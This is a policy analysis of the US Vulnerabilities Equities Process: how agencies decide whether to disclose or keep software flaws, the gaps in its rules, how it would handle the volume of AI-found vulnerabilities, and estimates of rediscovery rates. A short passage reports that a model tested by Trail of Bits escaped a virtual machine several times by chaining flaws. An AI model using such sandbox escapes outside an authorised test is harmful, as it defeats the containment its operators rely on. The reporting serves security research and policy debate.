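If each of the ten has one vote, the three most likely to want a flaw for espionage or military operations (Defense, the CIA and the Director of National Intelligence) can't win alone. Adding Justice, which may want flaws for criminal investigations, makes four. But this count may not match how they actually vote. The votes are secret, and a department with little at stake in a firewall might well defer to the agency that understands it best.

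The board tries to reach consensus and, if it can't, decides by majority vote. An agency with a stake can appeal the result to the National Security Council (NSC), where the president's senior officials settle security policy. If Homeland Security lost the vote on the firewall, for example, it could still try to persuade the White House.

The 2010 policy had a small bias towards disclosure. When the specialists unanimously recommended releasing a flaw, the board could let their recommendation take effect without considering it. The policy had no such provision for unanimous recommendations to keep a flaw.

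### The criteria

An annex to the 2017 charter lists the questions for the agencies to weigh, in four groups. The defensive group is much the longest.

Some of its questions concern exposure: how widely people use the product, how many versions have the flaw, what access an attacker would need, and how likely an attacker is to learn of the flaw. Others concern the damage an attacker could do and whether anyone would notice. For the firewall, most of the answers favour disclosure, because many organisations use it, it faces the internet, and its purpose is to keep intruders out.

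The remaining defensive questions are whether users can protect themselves by changing a setting, whether the maker will produce a working patch, and whether enough users would install it to offset the harm of showing attackers where the flaw was. Because of the last question, even the defensive criteria can support secrecy. An agency could cite the low patching rates that Verizon found and argue that disclosure would help criminals more than hospitals. Sometimes that will be true, but it is also a convenient argument for an agency that wants to keep the flaw, and it assumes that nobody else has already found the flaw.

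The second group of considerations covers intelligence, law enforcement and military operations. Agencies consider how useful the flaw has been and might become, whether it works against high-priority targets, and whether they could get the same benefit another way. If the NSA can already read the ministry's mail by another route, its case for keeping the firewall flaw is weaker. Agencies also ask whether disclosure would reveal intelligence sources or methods.

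The criteria include one question each on commerce and foreign relations, and both are narrower than their headings suggest. They cover only what would happen to the government's relations with industry, or with other countries, if people learned that it had known about the flaw. Damage to American companies from the flaw itself comes under the defensive criteria. No question specifically covers damage to allies, such as a country whose hospitals use the affected firewall, although the State Department could raise the matter.

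The annex gives the questions no weights, and several are very hard to answer. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, says in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that no reliable formula exists for this kind of risk assessment. Even Microsoft has trouble working out who is exposed to a flaw, because other firms build its code into medical devices, banking machines and other products. The board is therefore probably also guessing how many systems a flaw affects.

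### Options between disclosure and retention

The board can also choose something in between, and the charter gives four examples.

- The government can tell certain organisations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw. It might advise hospitals to turn off the firewall's remote-management page, for instance. The advice has to be vague enough not to give the flaw away, which also makes it easier to ignore.
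- The government can limit its own use of the flaw. The board might allow the NSA to use it against one ministry and nobody else. This reduces the chance that a target notices and captures the exploit, but does nothing for other owners of the firewall.
- It can inform American and allied government bodies at a classified level. They can then protect their own systems, while everyone without a clearance stays exposed.
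- It can let the maker know by "indirect means". The charter doesn't explain the phrase. Passing the information through a third party, so that the maker never learns that an intelligence agency was the source, would seem to fit.

These options make the VEP more flexible, but they also make it harder to say how much the government discloses. If the NSA warns the Pentagon and a few allies about the firewall, it has shared the flaw with defenders, but the manufacturer still can't fix it.

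### After the decision

If the board decides to disclose, the agency that submitted the flaw normally tells the maker within seven business days where possible. It can ask another agency to do this, as an NSA team might if it didn't want to identify itself to the maker. If nobody objects at any stage, the deadlines add up to about thirteen business days from submission to disclosure. A disputed flaw can take much longer, because it may have to wait for the next monthly meeting and then go to the NSC.

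The agency is also expected to follow up with the maker. If the maker refuses to fix the flaw or moves too slowly given the risk, the agency informs the secretariat, and the government can take other steps to protect users.

If the board decides to retain the flaw, it reviews the case each year until it discloses the flaw, the flaw becomes public, or something else removes the danger. According to Zero Day, an agency that learns that criminals or a foreign government are exploiting the flaw must notify the secretariat, and the members then have one business day to decide whether to disclose it. If nobody notices the exploitation, the board reconsiders only at the yearly review.

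### What the process leaves out

Some flaws never reach the board. The public text on these exclusions is short and rather loosely worded, and people often describe it as more definite than it is.

The charter recognises that agreements with foreign or private-sector partners, such as nondisclosure agreements and memoranda of understanding, may restrict the government's options for disclosing a flaw. Paragraph 5.4 sets out how agencies handle the exceptions, which it describes as restrictions from "partner agreements and sensitive operations". The agency that holds such a flaw lists it internally and reports it directly to the board's chair. The other members learn only how many flaws each agency has excepted. A classified annex details the categories.

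Zero Day goes further, describing flaws as exempt from review if they were bought under a nondisclosure agreement or obtained from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. The classified annex may well work that way, but the public wording establishes only that such agreements can limit what the government does. A flaw might still go through review if its agreement permits disclosure. The 2010 policy also included flaws from the private sector and foreign allies in its general scope. The terms on which the government got a flaw seem to matter more than who supplied it.

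Those terms can produce perverse results. Zero Day explains that a seller would want a nondisclosure agreement when it hopes to sell the same flaw to other customers. Several buyers may then hold the flaw, which is a strong reason to repair it, but the agreement keeps it from the board. Exclusions for foreign partners are better justified, since Britain might stop sharing flaws with the NSA if an American committee could hand them to the manufacturer.

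"Sensitive operations" may be the widest category, because the public text doesn't define it and it doesn't depend on a promise to anyone outside the government. If the NSA were already using the firewall flaw in a delicate operation, it might claim this exception, and the board would see only a total that included the case.

The process also favours defenders by excluding flaws found during security research or incident response that the finder intends to disclose promptly. These don't need a decision from the board. A red team that wanted to tell the firewall's maker straight away might be able to use this exclusion, depending on whether its work counts as research. VEP figures therefore probably leave out some of the flaws that government defenders report.

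### How the rules became public

The VEP grew out of a 2008 presidential cybersecurity directive, which led to a plan for using offensive capabilities to defend American systems. Before then, some agencies had their own ways of handling flaws, but the government had no common process. The resulting 2010 policy was secret, and its test was what best served the government's missions. The 2017 charter puts the public's interest in cybersecurity first.

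For the first few years, agencies largely ignored the policy. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and it was doing so internally. Its decisions weren't reaching the NSC, and the other agencies weren't properly involved. Although the VEP had a board and an appeals procedure on paper, a dual-mission agency was judging its own findings.

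That changed after the discovery in April 2014 of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that websites use to encrypt traffic. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known of the flaw for at least two years and had exploited it. The government denied this and, in its denial, revealed that it had a process for such decisions. Daniel (2014), in *Heartbleed*, then published nine questions to put to any agency that wanted to keep a flaw secret. Most have close counterparts in the 2017 annex, including how badly the government needs the intelligence and how likely someone else is to find the flaw. Another was whether the government could use the flaw briefly and then disclose it. The annex has no direct equivalent, though a limit on use can have much the same effect.

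Daniel also wrote that the White House had "re-invigorated" the existing policy that spring. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, requested the documents in May 2014 and sued in July. By the time of the main ruling in *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. National Security Agency et al*, only the 2010 policy was still in dispute. The government had released a redacted version in September 2015, and it released a nearly complete one in January 2016. The court upheld the remaining redactions that March, according to EFF. None of the released documents appeared to be newer than 2010, which led EFF to doubt that the White House had done much to reinvigorate the process. The White House may still have changed its practice without writing new rules.

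The White House published the current charter in November 2017. In FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017), Andi Wilson of New America, a think tank, welcomed the charter's list of participants and its deadlines, but pointed out that it was "policy not law" and that any administration could change it "with the stroke of a pen".

### How much the government discloses

The best-known figure on government disclosure, 91%, comes from the NSA's own internal review, not the VEP. NSA's *Infographic* (2015) states that the agency had historically released more than 91% of the flaws that went through that review and were in products made or used in the United States. Makers had already fixed some of the rest, and the NSA had kept the others for national security reasons.

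According to Nextgov's *NSA chief says agency discloses '91 percent' of zero day bugs* (2015), Admiral Michael Rogers, then the NSA's director, said the agency had disclosed about 91% of the previously unknown flaws it discovered in the previous year. His statement is looser than the infographic, since it covers one year instead of the agency's whole history and omits the condition about internal review. The infographic is the safer source because it shows what the NSA was counting.

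Even in the careful version, the percentage is little help in estimating the size of the NSA's stockpile. Nine percent could mean nine flaws out of 100 or 900 out of 10,000. All flaws also count equally in the figure, so an agency could disclose many minor ones, keep a few that open most of the world's firewalls, and still report disclosing 91%.

A bigger problem is that the NSA's figure doesn't show when the agency disclosed the flaws. A flaw that it exploited for three years and then reported would count as disclosed. Current and former officials told The Japan Times (2015) that the NSA often used flaws in its own attacks before telling the makers. The officials were anonymous, but their account is consistent with the figure.

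In 2019, Congress required the Director of National Intelligence to send the intelligence committees a classified report each year with the number of flaws submitted to the VEP, the number disclosed, and the number in each category excluded under paragraph 5.4. An unclassified appendix must give the total disclosed and how many of those the makers are known to have patched. A 2022 amendment requires the director to publish the appendix. The director can skip the report in a year when the VEP's own annual report has already given Congress the same information.

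The only appendix that seems to be public is the one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which Senator Ron Wyden published as the Biden administration was ending. In fiscal 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws through the VEP, of which 29 were new submissions and ten were reconsiderations from earlier years. Zero Day notes that there should also be appendices going back to 2018. No count for any year after fiscal 2023 appears to have come out.

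Nobody can calculate a disclosure rate from the 39 disclosed flaws without knowing how many flaws entered the process. If the 29 new submissions that the board disclosed were 91% of all new submissions, it kept about three. If they were half, it kept 29. Either could be true, and neither figure includes the flaws that agencies excluded from review.

The ten reconsiderations show that the board sometimes reverses an earlier decision to keep a flaw, so the yearly review isn't purely a formality. About a quarter of the year's disclosures therefore involved flaws that the government had held for some time. The appendix doesn't explain the reversals. The board may have decided that the danger had grown, or the agencies may no longer have needed the flaws. Somebody else may have started exploiting them, and the number of such cases would help outsiders judge how risky it is to keep a flaw.

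The appendix also omits the number of patched flaws because the intelligence agencies don't collect it. This is odd, since the 2010 policy required agencies to report to the secretariat who had received a flaw, when, and what mitigations followed, and under the current charter, the disclosing agency should follow up with the maker. Either the agencies aren't following up, or their information isn't reaching the office that reports to Congress. Unless the government finds out whether disclosed flaws were fixed, it can't know how much good disclosing them did.

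### Whether the process restrains agencies

People who know the VEP well disagree about how much difference it makes. Some think it is basically sound. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, published after the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA hacking tools, calls it a good process for a critical function, but with apparent loopholes that the NSA and FBI used. On this view, the president should close the loopholes and publish more, but can keep the basic design.

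The NSA doesn't always want to keep the flaws it finds, which is one reason to take this view seriously. Healey and Daniel, who argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that AI now requires changes to the VEP, recall that the agency's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the makers. The VEP makes the agency defend its preference to other departments, whose interests also count in the decision.

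Sceptics reply that outsiders can't tell whether this changes anything. An aide to Senator Wyden told Zero Day that the public doesn't know how many decisions are unanimous, how often the offensive agencies outvote the defensive ones, or how many outcomes result from an appeal. Wyden's office also doesn't think the classified reports give the committees enough information for proper oversight. Its view carries some weight because Wyden sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee, whose members receive those reports.

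People who run intelligence operations worry instead that disclosing a flaw could lose intelligence that might have stopped a terrorist attack, a risk Daniel acknowledged in 2014. Also, if the board forced the NSA to disclose most of the flaws it finds, the agency would have more reason to buy flaws under nondisclosure agreements, where the board may have no say. Tightening the rules for the agency's own discoveries without changing the exclusions could therefore leave the stockpile about as large as before, with more of it also held by other buyers.

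Neither the government nor its critics have published how often the board has overruled an agency that wanted to keep a flaw, which is the figure that would do most to settle the argument. The VEP restrains agencies if the board regularly overrules them. If it almost never does, the agencies' own preferences probably explain the results, including any high rate of disclosure. The sceptics' best evidence is still the period from 2010 to 2013, when the rules were in force but most agencies didn't follow them. The ten flaws reconsidered in 2023 suggest that the process has been more active since then, but not that the board has overruled any agency.

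The default could also change. Jason Healey, a Columbia University scholar who used to work at CISA, told Zero Day that the Trump administration might start keeping flaws unless there was a reason to disclose them. The law would not prevent this. It gives an intelligence agency 30 days to tell the committees about a significant change in how it decides what to submit. It also refers to the 2017 charter "or any successor document", so Congress expected that a president might replace the rules. Only the intelligence agencies have to report changes, so Cyber Command does not.

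### Who runs it now

The NSA still provides the secretariat under the charter, and the board still makes the decisions. The director of the VEP is responsible for making sure that agencies carry out the policy. The charter gives that role to the president's Cybersecurity Coordinator, a post on the NSC staff, "or an equivalent successor". The White House abolished the coordinator's post in 2018, and the government doesn't seem to have said publicly who directs the VEP today.

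The National Cyber Director is an obvious candidate for the "equivalent successor", since Congress created that office in 2021 to advise the president on cybersecurity. But the office is separate from the NSC staff, and the successor could instead be a senior NSC official. It is therefore unclear whether Sean Cairncross's departure as National Cyber Director, which Axios first reported on November 19, 2026, changed who directs the VEP.

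Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, is now acting National Cyber Director, according to *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026). If the National Cyber Director holds the VEP role, an official from the department that oversees both the NSA and Cyber Command is now responsible for the process, at least until the Senate confirms a permanent director. If someone on the NSC staff holds it, the firewall's manufacturer has no public way to find out who.

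## Putting AI findings through the US process

The public part of the charter has no separate rule for flaws found with AI, and no official appears to have explained how the VEP treats them. An unnamed official came closest in June, confirming that Mythos had found flaws in classified systems. Those remarks, which Constantin reported, were about a security test and don't make clear whether anyone told the makers of the affected software.

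The published figures don't help either, because ODNI's count of 39 disclosures is for fiscal 2023, and *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, dates the first discovery of an unknown vulnerability by an AI model to 2024.

The rules and the agencies' incentives suggest that agencies would disclose most of the AI-found flaws that go through review, because disclosure is the default and an agency gains little from a flaw in software that its targets don't use. An agency would argue hardest to keep flaws secret in products like the mail server, which both the hospitals and the foreign ministry run. But many AI findings may never reach the board.

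### Five ways a flaw can reach an agency

| How the agency gets the flaw | Does the VEP require a review? |
|---|---|
| It finds the flaw itself with the model | Required once the agency has confirmed the flaw |
| A contractor finds it | Required once the contractor tells the agency; possibly avoidable until then |
| The AI developer or a partner shares it before a patch exists | Required if the software's maker doesn't know of it; avoidable if the maker does |
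| It comes under a nondisclosure agreement | Unclear; the agreement may keep it from the board |
| It is an unvalidated item in a list of thousands | Unclear |

An agency that confirms a zero-day with the model's help must submit it for review, because the U.S. government charter applies when the government "obtains knowledge of newly discovered and not publicly known vulnerabilities", whatever tool it used. The main way around this is the exception for sensitive operations, which AI may make easier to use. If a model finds the mail-server flaw and writes the exploit overnight, the agency could start using the flaw before anyone submits it, then argue that review would endanger an operation already under way. Whether that argument would work depends on the classified annex.

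It is harder to say when the government "obtains knowledge" of a flaw if a contractor finds it. Suppose a company tests the mail server for the NSA, using its own account with an AI developer, and discovers a flaw. The NSA must submit the flaw once the company describes it to the agency. The public rules don't make clear whether the company's knowledge counts as the government's before then.

The U.S. government's 2010 policy seems to have been meant to cover contractors' findings. It exempted from review flaws found in open, unclassified research with federal sponsorship, including research by companies working for the government, though it still required that the secretariat be notified of them. That exemption would have been unnecessary if companies' findings were already outside the process. Even so, a contractor can sell an agency the use of an exploit without explaining the flaw behind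 it, which may leave the agency with nothing it can submit for review.

More companies may soon be in this position. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a security policy newsletter, reported that the Justice Department and Homeland Security were due to produce operating procedures for a private-sector offensive cyber programme by about October 11. If companies in the programme search for flaws themselves, the procedures would need to specify when those flaws enter the VEP.

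When an AI developer or one of its partners tells an agency about a flaw, the agency must submit it for review unless the software's maker already knows about it. A flaw the maker knows about counts as publicly known, even if it hasn't been patched.

Anthropic's figures show how many flaws could fall outside the process for this reason. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects by November 2, and 4,458 of them had no known patch. Not all of those are open flaws, and Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an outside check. But an agency that learned the details of the real ones could exploit them without a VEP review.

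Agencies might learn such details through Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse, which the law firm Wiley describes in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). Telling the maker first is the responsible choice for an AI developer, but it also removes the flaw from the VEP. A developer that wants to stop an agency from exploiting the flaw in the meantime must therefore rely on the terms under which it shares the information.

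A nondisclosure agreement may keep a flaw from the board, though only the classified annex would show whether it can. Early access creates a new version of this problem because Executive Order 14409 attaches nondisclosure requirements to it. If an agreement defined confidential information to include everything the model produces, it could restrict disclosure of a flaw in a third party's mail server, even if neither side intended that. A sentence in the agreement allowing the agency to report flaws to the makers of the affected software would prevent this. Congress might notice if agencies began to rely on such agreements, because the U.S. Code requires the yearly classified report to give the number of excluded flaws in each category.

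### Unconfirmed findings

The biggest gap in the rules concerns raw lists of possible flaws. Outside firms confirmed about 94% of the possible flaws from Anthropic that they reviewed, so an unreviewed one may well be real too. But Anthropic prioritises the more serious findings, so the rate for the rest could be lower.

Other figures make raw lists look much less useful. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, built a system that generated tens of thousands of findings over ten months. According to an August issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), these had led to only 12 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known flaws), and another dozen were still going through disclosure. CVEs are an incomplete measure, though, because flaws in a client's private software wouldn't normally get one. The same system found more than 100 real critical flaws in two days during one investigation of a break-in.

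It is therefore hard to say what an agency with a list of 30,000 candidates knows. For reports to Congress, the U.S. Code defines a vulnerability as a weakness that "could be exploited", which might well cover many unconfirmed items. The agency can reasonably reply that a guess isn't knowledge and that nine other agencies shouldn't spend time on guesses. Many reports do describe harmless mistakes. Stenberg (2026), who maintains curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, finds that polished, technically correct reports are often wrong about security. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, he describes AI as great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context.

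But the agency chooses which items to confirm. Its offensive team could search the list for software that the foreign ministry runs, confirm the two or three most promising items, and submit only those. Thousands of others would stay on the agency's servers without the makers being told, even though nobody had decided to retain them.

If an intelligence agency adopted a rule that AI findings don't count until a person has confirmed them, it might have to report the rule to Congress as a significant change in how it decides what to submit. The U.S. Code requires agencies to write such reports in unclassified form, with a classified annex if needed, but doesn't require anyone to publish them. The intelligence committees could ask whether any agency has filed such a report about AI findings.

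### How much work a full review would take

The number of flaws found with AI has grown quickly. Through most of 2025, reports of such flaws came in single or double digits, according to IAPS. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which found more than 500 in open-source software, and Mythos then found thousands. The total number of flaws made public in 2026, including those found without AI, passed 100,000 on November 13. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) notes that this was more than double the total for 2025.

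Nobody outside the government knows how many flaws an agency finds with these models. Anthropic's total of 5,087 can be used as a substitute, though none of those flaws would need a review because the maintainers already know about them.

If each of the ten agencies on the board spent one hour on each of 5,000 flaws, the review would take 50,000 hours, or 25 years of one person's work at 2,000 hours a year. At that rate, the 39 flaws disclosed in fiscal 2023 would have taken 390 hours, or about ten weeks. The VEP presumably covered more than 39 flaws that year, since the government keeps some secret, but even ten times as many would have taken only about two years.

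Twenty-five full-time staff would not be a huge expense for the US government. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the bugs that Mythos found, according to Hendrix and Faler. But an hour is probably too short. Stenberg says assessing a report takes "hours to days per issue", and better reports take longer because they can't be dismissed at a glance. Suppose the agency submitting a flaw spends two working days on it, and the other nine accept its technical findings and spend an hour each on their own interests. The total rises to 125,000 hours, or more than 62 working years. The staff would also need security clearances and enough technical knowledge to question the NSA, and such people are hard to find.

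The board could run out of time even if the specialists had enough. If the specialists disagreed about 1% of 5,000 flaws a year, the board would have about four cases at each monthly meeting. If they disagreed about 10%, it would have about 42, which would take more than ten hours at 15 minutes each.

### Four ways to reduce the work

The government could review a random sample, group flaws by product, disclose the less serious ones automatically, or make agencies argue only for the flaws they want to keep secret. Rough estimates for 5,000 flaws show how much each approach might save.

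| Approach | Assumption | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| Review every flaw | Ten agencies spend an hour each on every flaw | 25 |
| Review a random sample | They do this for 200 flaws | 1 |
| Group flaws by product | They spend an hour each on 680 products | 3.4 |
| Disclose less serious flaws automatically | They review the 56% of flaws rated high or critical | 14 |
| Presume disclosure unless an agency objects | They spend a day each on 100 disputed flaws | 4 |

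Sampling takes the least work, but somebody still has to decide what to do with the 4,800 flaws outside the sample. It also tends to miss rare items. If an agency had hidden five valuable flaws among 5,000 minor ones, a random sample of 200 would have less than a one-in-five chance of including any of them. Sampling would work better as an audit, where an inspector with the right clearance could pick items from an agency's raw list and ask what the agency did with each one.

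Grouping makes sense because many of the VEP's questions have the same answer for every flaw in a product, such as who uses it, whether foreign targets do, and how reliably its maker issues patches. But the flaws can be very different. About a dozen of the CVE records on Anthropic's list are for wolfSSL, a library that encrypts network traffic. They range from low-severity memory errors to a critical flaw that lets an attacker forge security certificates. An agency that wanted the certificate flaw might argue for keeping the whole group secret. Grouping would therefore need a rule that an agency can keep secret only the individual flaws it has made a case for.

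Automatic disclosure would remove from the review the flaws that are least worth arguing about. The estimate in the table is based on Anthropic's list, where a little under half of the CVE records are rated low or medium. But severity ratings are often a bad guide to what an attacker can do. The Exim flaw, for example, is rated only medium, although Anthropic lists it as leading to code execution. Rapid7, a security company, warns in *Modernizing Global Vulnerability Standards For The Age Of AI* (2026) that traditional scores can miss how attackers combine several lesser flaws into a serious break-in.

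Models can make these combinations too. The security firm Trail of Bits asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of a virtual machine, which is meant to seal a program off from the rest of the computer. According to a September 2026 issue of *Policy Pulse*, the model escaped three times. One escape combined a known flaw with a bug that developers had fixed without giving it a CVE, and another used three zero-days.

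Under automatic disclosure, rating a flaw too low would do the public little harm, because the maker would still get the report. The agency, however, could lose the chance to exploit the flaw, so it would have a reason to rate useful flaws higher or to claim that a minor flaw was part of an important combination. CISA, or another agency that doesn't hack, would be a better choice to assign the ratings.

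A stronger presumption of disclosure would reduce the review work without relying on ratings. The charter already makes disclosure the default, but every submitted flaw, however minor, goes to all the members. The government could set a deadline, say 30 days, after which the software's maker gets the report unless an agency has argued in writing for keeping the flaw secret. The other agencies could then spend a day on each disputed flaw and finish in four working years.

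If the deadline ran only from when a person confirmed the flaw, the agency could easily evade it by delaying confirmation. But if it ran from the model's report, makers might receive thousands of unchecked claims. Open-source maintainers already get too many of these. Stenberg ended curl's rewards for security reports in February 2026, after many false AI-written reports. One compromise would be to count the deadline from the model's report and require the agency to confirm the item, reject it or hand it to CISA within that time. With random audits of compliance, a presumption of disclosure seems the most workable of the four approaches. It would still need to cover flaws acquired under nondisclosure agreements, or agencies would have a reason to acquire more flaws that way.

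### Calls to change the VEP

Healey and Daniel, who both know the process well, want to go further than adding staff. In September, they argued that the coming flood of AI-found flaws demands changes to how the United States retains flaws for offensive operations. Their article's subtitle, "Moving Beyond the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process", suggests a substantial change. They start from the premise that most governments hack, partly to protect themselves, so they are not arguing against government hacking as such.

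Daniel's support for change matters because he defended the existing process in 2014. The review-load figures offer some independent support for the view that agencies can't examine every flaw individually once they find thousands a year. But the figures don't show that the charter's criteria are wrong, because an agency could still apply those criteria to the mail-server flaw if it didn't also have to apply them to 4,999 others.

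Rapid7 presented its proposals at a White House consultation with companies in June. It wants the VEP updated too, but its more detailed proposals concern public vulnerability records. It wants these records to recognise verified AI demonstrations that a flaw is exploitable and to show whether a flaw could form part of a larger attack. It also wants AI-found flaws to come with guidance on whether an attacker can reach the faulty code. The same information would help the VEP's members, who have to judge what access an attacker needs and how much damage could follow.

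Rapid7 also notes that NIST, the US standards agency, acknowledged in April that its National Vulnerability Database could no longer keep pace with the growing number of flaws and that it would start ranking them by risk. NIST mostly handles flaws that are already public. A committee of ten agencies that has to argue about secret ones is unlikely to cope better with a similar increase.

Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, puts more emphasis on repair. Schneier (2026) posted the abstract of her paper on June 1 in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*. Hathaway sees growing tension between the offensive and defensive interests in a flaw, and calls for faster repair, large-scale coordination of patching and investment in automated fixes. Better VEP rules can't do this repair work, and so few of Anthropic's reports are known to have led to patches that sending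 maintainers more won't by itself make hospitals safer. Faster repair would also make it harder for agencies to justify secrecy by arguing that disclosure helps attackers more than defenders.

### Whether abundance favours disclosure

One argument is that the government should disclose more flaws as they become easier to find. If a model can find another way into the foreign ministry's mail server next week, the agency gives up little by reporting the flaw it found today. The charter already asks whether an agency could get the same intelligence by other means, and good models should make this possible more often. Keeping a flaw secret may also be less useful than it used to be, because other people with similar tools could find the same flaw. A researcher has already found new flaws with Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*. Stenberg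 gets duplicate reports because several people run the same tools on curl.

But an abundance of flaws also makes it easy to build a large stockpile. An agency that found 100 flaws and disclosed 90% of them would keep ten. If it found 5,000 and disclosed 98%, it would keep 100. Its disclosure rate would improve while its stockpile grew tenfold, and the users of many more products might be exposed. An agency with many flaws in reserve could also use each one more freely, which would give targets more chances to capture an exploit and reuse it.

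The argument that agencies now lose little by giving up a flaw depends on whether another flaw can replace it, so it is strongest for the flaws they care least about. An agency that wants to impersonate a secure website can use the wolfSSL certificate flaw, but a dozen minor memory errors in the same library may be no use to it. Similarly, there may be thousands of new flaws in open-source software but only one that gives access to a particular ministry's mail server. If the makers of major products use the same models to fix their code, useful flaws in those products could become scarcer, and agencies would then have more reason to keep the few they find.

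This makes the number of flaws that agencies keep more informative than the percentage they disclose. Members of the intelligence committees can roughly work out from the yearly classified report how many new flaws the agencies kept. But the law doesn't require the report to include the total still held from earlier years, or the unconfirmed flaws on an agency's raw lists.

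## Estimating how long a retained flaw stays secret

The danger posed by the flaws an agency keeps depends largely on how long they stay secret. A flaw can stop being secret if someone else finds it independently, which is called rediscovery, or if someone steals or captures the agency's exploit. Researchers have some data on rediscovery, but nearly all of it is from before AI models could find flaws. Only a few thefts are known, but they led to some of the most expensive cyberattacks in history.

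### The RAND estimate

The best-known figure for rediscovery, 5.7% a year, comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a study from RAND, an American research organisation. It analysed 207 exploits and the flaws behind them, dating from 2002 to 2016. The exploits came from a private research group that the study calls BUSBY and treats as a stand-in for a government's hackers. Fifty-five of the flaws were in Microsoft products and 39 in Linux.

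To estimate the rate, the researchers divided the 14 years into windows of equal length. At the end of each window, they calculated the share of flaws held by BUSBY that had become public because somebody else found them. Before the next window, they removed those flaws and added BUSBY's new discoveries. The published rate is the median of these shares, which was 5.7% for one-year windows, 0.87% for 90-day windows and 40% when the whole period was a single window.

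*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* estimates how long a flaw stays secret, using a method from medical research that allows for flaws still secret when the study ended. The average was 6.9 years. A quarter of the flaws became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

These two results are less consistent than they seem. If flaws became public at a constant rate and lasted 6.9 years on average, about 13.5% would become public each year, more than twice the published 5.7%. One likely reason is that the 5.7% is a median, which would barely change if an agency lost very few flaws in most years and a great many in two or three. The lifetimes may also include flaws that became public in some way other than independent discovery. Even by RAND's own data, 5.7% is therefore probably too low an estimate of the yearly risk for a typical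 flaw.

Others doubted that flaws last so long. Brown, whose company Exodus sells zero-days, told Motherboard that the average shelf life was closer to one year, with a maximum of three (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*). This is one seller's impression, and Exodus may sell flaws in products whose code changes quickly, such as browsers. But if the average is one year and flaws become public at a constant rate, 63% would become public in the first year.

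### Counting duplicate reports

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used bug reports instead of a private stockpile. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two separate parties reported it to its maker. They collected 2,679 records of mostly high-severity and critical flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL. Of these, 340 (12.7%) had at least one duplicate. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

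The rediscovery rate for OpenSSL was only 3.5%, but the project kept poor records of duplicates. Its list credits one discoverer for Heartbleed, although two teams found that flaw within days of each other.

People often quote a higher range from this study, 15 to 20% a year, which comes from Herr and colleagues' first version, from July 2017. They then discovered that some of the duplicates in Chrome's records were the same flaw reported twice by Google's automated testing tool or by one person. The October revision left these out. It also dropped an estimate that rediscovery of the US government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year.

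Even the corrected figure isn't quite a yearly rate. People have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out, so the data could include duplicates only from the period between the first report and the patch. For some open-source projects, that period may be as short as a week. If it averaged three months and people kept rediscovering flaws at a steady rate, 12.7% would amount to about 42% over a full year. The real rate probably isn't steady, though. In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within about a month of the first report, perhaps because some flaws are easy to find or because researchers were following the same leads.

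### Why the two studies disagree

The flaws RAND studied came from a group that searched for flaws it could use to break in. The duplicate reports cover a much wider range of flaws, including many that an intelligence agency would not bother to keep. More people find the easier flaws, and this may also be true of the less serious ones. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug-reporting programmes, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most serious flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1% in the next most serious category. In this respect, RAND's sample is probably closer to what the NSA holds.

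The studies also counted different events. RAND counted a rediscovery only when a flaw held by one private group also became publicly known. Herr and colleagues counted any flaw found by two independent parties, including Google's own security team. All the software they studied was open source, whereas about 60% of the flaws RAND studied were in closed products, whose source code outsiders can't read.

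Herr and colleagues argue that these differences don't fully explain the gap, especially over short periods. Android reached 20.2% and Chrome 9.5% within three months, while RAND's 90-day figure is below 1%. They point out that RAND had accurate dates for only about 127 of its flaws and kept the data secret, so nobody else can check the result. Their own data are public, but they acknowledge that nobody outside government knows how the flaws in a government stockpile differ from the ones people report.

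The Shadow Brokers' leak of NSA tools provides a small direct test of rediscovery. Someone else had already found and used one of the five serious flaws in the leak, a rate of 20%. Herr and colleagues warn against trusting this figure because nobody knows what share of the NSA's flaws leaked.

### What the rates mean for 50 flaws

A simple model turns these rates into numbers of flaws. If the risk is the same at every moment, the chance that somebody else has found a given flaw by time t is

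P(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

where λ is the rate per year. For a yearly chance p, λ is −ln(1 − p), so 5.7% a year gives a λ of 0.059 and 20% gives 0.223. If AI tools led other people to find half of the remaining flaws every six months, λ would be 1.386. That last rate is an assumption, chosen to show what a large change would do.

| Assumed rate | Found after six months | After one year | After three years | After five years |
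|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year (RAND's median) | 1 | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| 13.5% a year (implied by RAND's average life) | 3 | 7 | 18 | 26 |
| 20% a year (close to the Android figure) | 5 | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| Half every six months | 25 | 37 | 49 | 50 |

Even at the lowest rate, 5.7% a year, the chance that other people find at least one flaw in a stockpile of 50 in the first year is about 95%. An agency can reasonably say that any particular flaw will probably stay secret, but not that all of them will.

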